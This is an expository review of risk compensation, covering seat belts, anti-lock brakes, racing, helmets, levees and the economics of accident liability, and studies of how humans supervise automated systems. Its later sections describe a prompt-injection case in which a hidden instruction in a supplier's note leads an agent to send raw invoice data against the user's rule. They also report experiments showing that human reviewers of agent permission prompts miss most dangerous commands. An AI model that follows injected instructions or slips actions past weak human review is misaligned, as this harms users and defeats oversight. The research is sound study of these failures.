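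Reviewers may also catch less as the requests pile up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

reliability(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review while still catching every dangerous action. Each request beyond C lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60 per cent at the 45th request and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

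Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Most were chosen because they were hard to classify. A program called a guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the reviewer saw the rest. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions should go to the reviewer so that the least danger got through.

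| Capacity C | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For each reviewer capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let through more dangerous ones than sending 64 to 72 per cent of actions. When the guard approves a safe action automatically, the reviewer is less tired when a dangerous one arrives. This helps only because the guard identifies safe actions better than chance. If it chose at random, sending more actions to the reviewer would always stop more dangerous ones, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops a fifth of them and automatic approval stops none.

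Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and acknowledges that the harm from excessive review follows from that assumption. It would take a study of real reviewers to show whether their attention falls this way. The formula starts with a perfect reviewer and does not account for rest. The test set is also unusual, since 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. The simulation therefore shows that more review can make a system less safe, but its percentages don't show when a real reviewer should stop.

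A tired reviewer who weighs whether reading is worth the effort might do worse than Turan's reviewer. In the earlier illustration, with L at 5,000, reading is worthwhile only while d is above 0.4. If d followed Turan's curve for a capacity of 25, it would reach 0.4 at the 55th request. After that, the reviewer would save effort by approving everything unread and would catch nothing.

Even a fresh reviewer may have no clear standard to apply. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. If human reviewers differ as much, many approvals that look careless after an accident would have looked reasonable to another reviewer beforehand.

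### Who should pay for a mistake

Economists who study accident law ask which allocation of liability minimizes the total cost of accidents and their prevention. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the probability of an accident is 15 per cent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care gives the lowest total, although high care would prevent more accidents. A person who must pay for any accident they cause bears both the cost of care and the expected loss, and so chooses moderate care.

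The same arithmetic gives a different answer for the salesperson. Reading costs 2, but if a bad action does 5,000 of harm, reading lowers the expected harm by only 0.5. Making the salesperson pay for the harm therefore prevents none of it, because reading would still cost more than it saves.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the law look for the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident most cheaply, and much of the economics of accident law builds on that idea. Suppose the company that deploys the agent could test each command on a copy of the database. Each test costs 1 and the tests stop nine bad actions in ten, so the total per action, including the remaining harm, is 1.5. The total is 2.5 if the engineer reads each command, and 5 if the salesperson approves them unread. The company is the least-cost avoider, and it would run the tests if it,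 rather than the salesperson, had to pay for the harm. But if each test cost 4, the engineer would be the least-cost avoider, and it would make sense to hold the engineer liable.

Holding reviewers liable for harm they cannot prevent creates other problems. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that strict liability for harm people did not cause can lead them to take excessive care or give up a useful activity. For example, the salesperson refuses every command, or a qualified person might turn down the job.

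A negligence rule makes people pay only if they took less care than the law requires. This can protect reviewers, but the effect depends on how a court defines care. If opening and reading each request is enough, the salesperson will read, because the effort of 2 is less than the expected loss of 5. The reading protects the salesperson from being sued but does little for the company's customers. A court could avoid this by asking how much harm reading would have prevented, but it would need to know d.

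Courts also sometimes find a careful person negligent, because they usually see a single lapse and have trouble observing the person's general habit of attention. Shavell gives the example of a driver who can control that habit but not a sneeze or a brief lapse. A reviewer who handles hundreds of requests has many more chances of such a lapse than one who handles five.

Few reviewers could pay for a large accident. If a command does 5 million of damage and the reviewer has 50,000 to lose, the reviewer's incentive to be careful depends only on the 50,000. Shavell gives employees' inability to pay as one reason to make employers liable for harm their employees cause. Another is that an employer may understand the danger better and can reduce it in ways an employee cannot, such as buying a safer truck to carry hazardous waste. The main drawback of employer liability is more litigation, since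 the victim can sue both the employer and the employee.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that firms using AI agents will spend too little on checking them whenever the law lets part of the harm fall on others, and that strict liability would make firms willing to spend more.

It is harder to identify who could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost when several parties could each have prevented it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that the rule of holding that party liable can fail if the parties cannot see each other's costs and so cannot predict whom a court will hold liable. When either party takes care, both are less likely to be held liable, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other. For example, a deployer may skip testing a command because a reviewer will look at it, and the reviewer may then approve it, assuming the deployer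 has tested it.

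## Field studies of drivers, athletes and patients given protection

Field researchers studying risk compensation have to separate changes in behaviour from differences in who adopts the protection. Drivers who pay extra for airbags may be more careful than average to begin with. If they suffer few injuries, the airbags can look effective even when these drivers have started driving faster. Conversely, people buckle up more on dangerous roads, so a place with high belt use may have many road deaths even though the belts are saving lives there.

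Laws that require everyone to use a device reduce this problem, because legislators, not individual drivers, decide when use begins. Random assignment removes it. Researchers can also compare the same people with and without protection, or count deaths among people the device does not protect. A seat belt can harm a pedestrian only by changing how somebody drives, so pedestrian deaths are fairly good evidence of whether driving changed. Researchers can also use them to estimate how much of the offset falls on third parties.

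### Car regulation and seat-belt laws

In the mid to late 1960s the American government required new cars to have a set of safety features. These included seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that without them 20 per cent more people would die on the roads each year. Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and found no difference from the actual rate, which meant that about 100 per cent of the expected reduction in deaths had been offset. His most confident conclusion, reprinted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His figures implied that the rules had saved some car occupants but caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

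This result depends on the estimate of how many people would have died without regulation, and other researchers soon found that they could change it. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, a response published with Peltzman's reply, reconstructed his equations and found them unstable. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined different kinds of road death. When cars and motorcycles were treated separately, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths, and pedestrian deaths had not changed. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, calculated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little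 or no offset.

Unlike some other critics of Peltzman's 1975 study, Crandall and Graham (1984) detected some riskier driving in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, but the engineering benefit was much larger. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He stood by the theory and said that the continuing debate was about the size of the response in specific cases.

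Seat-belt laws gave researchers better data because American states passed them in different years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses three methods to analyse the same belt-use surveys and death records from the 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. The table gives the estimates of how deaths per mile driven change when belt use rises by 10 per cent (for instance, from 50 to 55 per cent of people in front seats).

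| Method | Car occupants | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states with one another | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Compare each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Also count only the belt use that the laws explain | −1.3% | −0.4% (not distinguishable from zero) |

In the first row, higher belt use goes with more deaths, probably because people in dangerous states buckle up more, not because belts kill the people who wear them. Earlier studies of belt use did not correct for this and reported the apparent increase in deaths as evidence for Peltzman. The third method deals with the problem because, as Cohen and Einav argue, when a state passed its law depended mostly on politics and little on recent deaths.

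The last figure in the table is "not distinguishable from zero", but there could still be a real effect, because the margin of error includes an increase of up to about 2 per cent. Roughly 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 occupants died each year. A 2 per cent increase would mean about 100 extra deaths outside cars, against about 465 fewer among occupants. Even then, harm to third parties would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved.

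In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, states that let the police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt ("primary" enforcement) had about 9 per cent more deaths among people outside cars. The increase disappeared in another version, and they did not explain it. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the work with data extended to 2019 and found that the increase was no longer statistically significant. But when they weighted states by population, three of four versions showed a rise in deaths outside cars after a state upgraded to primary enforcement. Their main estimates showed no effect on people outside cars, and a fall of 5 to 9 per cent in occupant deaths under primary laws.

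Anderson and colleagues also found that the benefit of primary laws grew over time. Occupant deaths were about 5 per cent lower in the year a law took effect and nearly 9 per cent lower after four years or more. The benefit would have shrunk if riskier behaviour had built up over those years and offset it.

Belts still save fewer lives than crash tests would suggest. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, contrast reductions of 40 to 60 per cent in studies of crashes with about 10 per cent in studies of whole states. They blame methods that look only at crashes and so ignore how drivers behave beforehand. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, and this difference accounts for much of the gap. A 45 per cent reduction applies to one belted person in one crash. If belts are that effective and use rises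 from 50 to 55 per cent, total occupant deaths should fall by about 2.9 per cent with no change in driving. Cohen and Einav estimate a fall of 1.3 per cent. Riskier driving could explain the remaining shortfall, but it could also arise because the most reckless drivers still don't buckle up, and the pedestrian figures make the second explanation more plausible.

### Airbags and anti-lock brakes

State totals cannot show which drivers adopted a device. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with airbags, and about as many switched to one with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking and skidding. The researchers modelled the choice of car separately from the chance of an accident. Safety-conscious drivers were more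 likely to buy both devices, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers were trading the extra safety for quicker trips.

That is a lot to infer from a null result. The study did not measure how fast anyone drove. Airbags do not prevent collisions, so finding no effect on collisions is what one would expect if drivers had not changed their behaviour. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in the original sample involved even a possible injury, which would have made it hard to detect the 20 per cent reduction that government engineers had predicted for early airbags.

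A trial in Munich provides stronger evidence about anti-lock brakes because it randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. An analysis of past crashes had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes. In the trial, taxis with and without the brakes crashed about equally often, though in different kinds of accident. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* lists six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do.

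Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the better brakes, but recklessness may not explain the whole result. A car that stops sharply may be hit from behind more often, and some drivers may use the brakes badly. The British transport laboratory TRL found that anti-lock brakes were associated with more accidents among older men and among women. It suggested that something about the systems kept many people from benefiting, even those who knew how the brakes worked. The Monash University Accident Research Centre called the real-world crash evidence for the brakes "thin and equivocal".

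Matthes (2010) found in a large set of German accident records that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control reduce the damage when another driver causes the accident. Part of the benefit therefore goes to people who did not pay for the equipment, whereas a protected driver who speeds up endangers pedestrians.

### Racing drivers

Aggressive driving can win a race but may save only a few minutes on an ordinary road, so an offset ought to be easier to find on a racetrack. American stock-car racing (NASCAR) also has features of a controlled experiment. Officials dictate the safety equipment, so drivers can't choose whether to adopt it, and similar cars race on the same tracks year after year.

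In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit found strong support for offsetting behaviour in NASCAR races. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they used race and accident data from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that making cars 10 per cent safer increased reckless driving by about 2 per cent. If "safer" means a lower chance of injury per accident and "reckless driving" means more accidents, injuries would fall by 8.2 per cent instead of 10, an offset of 18 per cent. Five drivers with long careers, whom they studied separately, also had more accidents as their cars became safer. This makes it less likely that a new generation of bolder drivers produced the result, but other changes in the sport over those two decades, such as different rules or closer competition, could still have contributed.

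In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel said that racing drivers obviously differ from ordinary motorists, then asked whether readers would drive more carefully with a dagger pointing at them from the steering wheel. Most people surely would, but a dagger turns a minor bump into a fatal accident, so we can learn little from this example about how drivers respond to a slightly better seat belt.

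Two other racing studies found more serious effects. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, reported that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and increased the risk to spectators and pit crews, who got none of the protection. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, which means drivers offset the entire safety gain. Drivers in the two sports are equally ambitious, yet the offsets were about a fifth and about 100 per cent, so a high reward for risk cannot be the whole explanation.

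### Helmets and HIV drugs

In a systematic review, 18 of 23 studies found no support for the idea that cyclists who feel safer in a helmet ride faster or break more rules. Three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely. This evidence is weaker than it seems because cautious people may be more inclined to buy helmets, which could hide some increase in risk-taking.

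Recording the same cyclists on many trips helps separate the effect of wearing a helmet from the reasons for wearing one. Schleinitz et al. (2018) did this with volunteers, who wore a helmet on 56 per cent of their rides. After the researchers adjusted for trip length, type of bicycle and the rider's age and sex, wearing a helmet made no significant difference to speed. Riders appeared to put on a helmet when they expected to go fast, which would look like risk compensation in a comparison without these adjustments.

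In a much-cited Norwegian experiment on the other side, Ross Phillips and colleagues had cyclists ride downhill with and without a helmet. People who normally wore one rode more slowly without it, and the researchers took this as support for risk compensation. People who did not normally wear one rode at about the same speed either way. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, a critique subtitled "a false conclusion and uncritical citations", argues that the experiment does not support its conclusion and that opponents of helmet laws cite it anyway. The critics have the better case on helmet laws, because these laws put helmets on people who don't wear them now, and in the experiment those people did not speed up. Regular wearers may have ridden more slowly because they felt exposed without their usual equipment.

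HIV prevention pills (known as PrEP) are a harder test, because they can replace condoms, which many people dislike. A placebo trial cannot measure how people behave when they know they are protected, since participants do not know which pill they are taking. The PROUD trial in England, published in 2016, therefore offered the drug openly to 544 people, mostly gay and bisexual men, half of them at once and half after a year. Three people in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86 per cent after allowing for time in the trial. That figure includes the effect of any change in behaviour. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections were similar in the two groups.

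Later evidence on sexually transmitted infections other than HIV is less reassuring. In 2018, Traeger and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of gay and bisexual men who knew they were taking PrEP. Most studies found an increase in sex without condoms, and the odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were about 59 per cent higher with PrEP. The true increase is probably smaller, because clinics test PrEP patients often and find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. The change in behaviour mostly raises risks that PrEP was never meant to reduce, and patients' partners share those risks.

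### Building behind levees

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, protects a whole community, and the community responds as councils permit new streets and families move in. The geographer Gilbert White made this argument about American flood control in 1945, and researchers now call this response the "levee effect".

In an invented example, a river floods 100 houses once every 20 years on average, so the expected loss is five houses a year. A levee that fails only once in 200 years cuts the expected loss to half a house a year. If the town then grows to 500 houses behind the levee, the expected loss rises to 2.5 houses a year, which offsets 44 per cent of the original reduction. The levee still halves the average loss, but a flood that overtops it now hits 500 houses instead of 100. Residents who look only at ordinary years won't notice this change until the levee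 fails.

Ding and colleagues (2023) found that urban growth on land protected by levees across the United States sped up by roughly 60 per cent after construction, compared with about 30 per cent in the surrounding counties. Towns that expect to grow have more reason to ask for a levee. The comparison with surrounding counties partly corrects for this, but flat land near a river may attract builders anyway.

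Growth behind a levee can be reasonable, since the land is useful and the benefits of living there may exceed the remaining risk. But a council collects taxes from the new houses and a developer sells them, while the buyers, their insurers and the taxpayers who fund disaster relief bear the loss when the levee fails. This is moral hazard as well as risk compensation, and it can build up over decades.

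### Do people restore a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it. This hypothesis, called risk homeostasis, predicts that better brakes or stronger cars will not reduce accidents in the long run, and that only measures that change the target will. It is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, which allows changes in behaviour to offset a safety measure's benefit to any degree.

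The Munich researchers set up their trial to test this hypothesis, which predicts equal accident rates. A result from Sweden also supports it. When the country switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40 per cent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Drivers evidently took more care while the roads felt strange. However, they may have relaxed because they had learned the new system, which would not require a fixed target level of risk.

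Evidence from seat-belt laws is a serious problem for the hypothesis. Deaths among car occupants fell and stayed down, with no consistent rise among people outside cars. The rate of road deaths in the United States fell by an average of 3 per cent a year between 1920 and 2010, according to Maheshri and Winston, which adds up to a drop of more than 90 per cent. On the website Science Serving Society, the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans gives Australia a road-death rate 92 per cent below Egypt's and attributes little of that gap to the vehicles.

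A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the target fell over time and is lower in Australia, but differences in the target could explain any death rate unless someone measures the target separately. In 1998, the safety researchers Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams wrote that studies had repeatedly refuted the hypothesis. It has failed as a general law, although the Munich and Formula One results suggest that a complete offset can occur in particular cases.

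### When offsets are large

Most of the offsets in these studies are partial or too small to detect. The large ones come mainly from people who gain a lot by taking risks. Racing drivers can win places, and a taxi driver who finishes a trip sooner can pick up another fare. A commuter wearing a seat belt gains little from extra speed and still has a lot to lose in a crash.

People also need to notice a protection before they can respond to it. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working whenever they stop hard on a wet road, but an airbag stays hidden until a crash. Noticing is not enough, because cyclists can hardly forget they are wearing a helmet, yet most studies do not find that they ride more dangerously with one. It may matter more whether the protection makes a tempting action safer. Better brakes make it safer to follow closely and PrEP makes sex without a condom safer, but a bicycle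 helmet does little to make a fast corner easier.

This is a pattern across a handful of cases, and few studies have tested it directly. According to the abstract of *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), another study of taxi drivers, little was known about which features of a safety measure cause people to adapt. Researchers have mostly studied one device at a time, in populations that differ in age, income and reasons for taking risks. Unlike partial automation for drivers, none of these devices takes over the job of paying attention.

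## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A reviewer who approves 200 actions without an accident may have checked all of them or none. Experimenters can tell the difference by planting an error and counting how many people catch it. However, participants usually have little to lose by missing it.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent)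 refused. Auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts, blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

Testers refused the command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. People who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random. In any case, the low starting rate explains more of the result than fatigue does. The reviewer in Turan's simulation caught every dangerous action at first and still caught a fifth of them when exhausted, which is a higher rate than these testers managed when fresh.

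Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. The other 110 got past both. Using both together would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone. If testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably hard for people to catch too.

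Real reviewers may do better than these testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Some testers may have recognised the danger but assumed that nothing in a test environment could be harmed. Other parts of the design should have helped them, because the command was obvious and people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

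Anthropic sells the product and published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, or how often the testers refused harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. These problems probably don't account for the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of what an engineer would catch while guarding a working database. University researchers have also found low detection rates. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had tampered with; 8.6 per cent noticed, and specialists did worse in some scenarios.

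Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible if such changes are rare enough for each to get proper attention, but the experiment did not test this.

### Inattention and missing information

A reviewer can miss a bad action because they didn't read the prompt, or because the prompt left out something they needed to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so even a careful reviewer who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's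 rule.

The experiment used four versions of the approval prompt, each with 20 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
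| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version of the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor, and has to decide whether this breaks the rule.

Adding the missing facts reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, so lack of information caused a large share of the errors. But reviewers with the full log still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, which lack of information can't explain. Some of them may have skimmed the log, and others may have read it without connecting an early step to the final one. Stating the consequence makes that connection for them, and unsafe approvals were 8.3 points lower with it. That difference is uncertain. After statistical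 adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the consequence was stated.

Missing information explains much less of Anthropic's result, because the dangerous command was visible on the screen. Testers who did not understand the command might still have missed the danger, so the experiment cannot distinguish inattention from lack of skill.

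Better prompts slow reviewers down and lead them to refuse more harmless requests. Compared with the short description, the last version led reviewers to refuse 37 more unsafe requests and 7 more harmless ones, out of 120 of each. That tradeoff is good when half the requests are malicious. If only one in 100 were malicious and people behaved the same way, reviewers would refuse about 19 more harmless requests for each extra unsafe one they stopped. A hundred decisions would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. People who rarely see a bad request would probably also be less attentive, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger then. Their volunteers were unpaid and they did not register the analysis in advance, so the size of each step in the table needs confirming.

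The reviewers also saw only correct statements of the consequence. In a separate test, the software that produces those statements detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confidently worded but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they propose testing reviewers with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Fewer prompts

If fatigue were the main problem, people who answered fewer prompts would judge them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three arrangements with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

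People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these seven. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a language model had judged to need a person's decision, and blocked 54 per cent. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They answered about 11 prompts on average and blocked 40 per cent.

The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When the assistant asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every prompt. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, which would be risk compensation, but Yan did not test this. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group alone.

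Approving these actions was not always a mistake. In the group that saw every prompt, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not rule out fatigue in longer sessions. It does show that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people check them more carefully. The language model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the second group, which approved 46 per cent of them. A check that relies on a person to act on its warnings can therefore lose much of its value.

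### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the prediction that better AI makes people less careful, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's actual score. Recruiters got their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. In the instructions, Dell'Acqua told them how often their AI was right. The table gives estimates for the 32 applications in the main part of the experiment.

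| AI the recruiter received | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 s |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75% | 30 s |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 s |
| Almost perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 19 s |

The study is well known for finding that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, but the evidence for this is thin. On the decision to interview or not, the difference is about one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.51). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10 according to how confident the recruiter was, and recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher (p = 0.05). He had registered both measures in advance. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's further claim, from his book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with high-quality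 AI made worse decisions than those with none, but the study's estimates point slightly the other way.

The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than any other group, while those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. This suggests that the worse AI made people work harder, rather than that the better AI made them lazy. The extra time may simply be what it takes to weigh up a doubtful suggestion. This pattern does not fit the model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, in which any AI reduces effort.

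Contrary to the usual lesson, Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. A recruiter who accepted every suggestion from the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time, while the recruiters who stayed involved were right 74 per cent of the time because they overruled the AI when it was right. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, so its accuracy may not have caused the difference in behaviour. The HBS AI Institute nevertheless counts the experiment among its foundational research.

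### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also found people overruling good advice, in an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

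About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little more often than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

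Yet the generic AI, which was discriminatory, changed who was successful. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, while those using this AI favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, but bias by nationality remained.

These results are compatible because a weak influence adds up when it always pushes the same way. Suppose employers choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and an AI that always prefers the man raises his chance of being hired from 50 to 55 per cent. The employers would go against the AI about 450 times but still hire about 100 more men than women. In the Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

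In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment agreed with a biased AI much more closely than the professionals in the European experiment did. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. A recommendation can easily determine the choice between equal candidates. The applicants in the European experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had more reasons of their own for choosing.

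### Wrong advice to doctors

Medical trials provide stronger evidence of automation bias. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

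That average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on each of the other three was about 28 points. It was probably wider among doctors who read the advice, since only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than errors harming the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline.

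An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI rating was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. According to the review, these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

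Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The mammogram study and the Pakistani trial did not require doctors to commit to an answer first, so they may show more deference than would occur in a clinic that asked doctors for their opinion before showing them the AI's.

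Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

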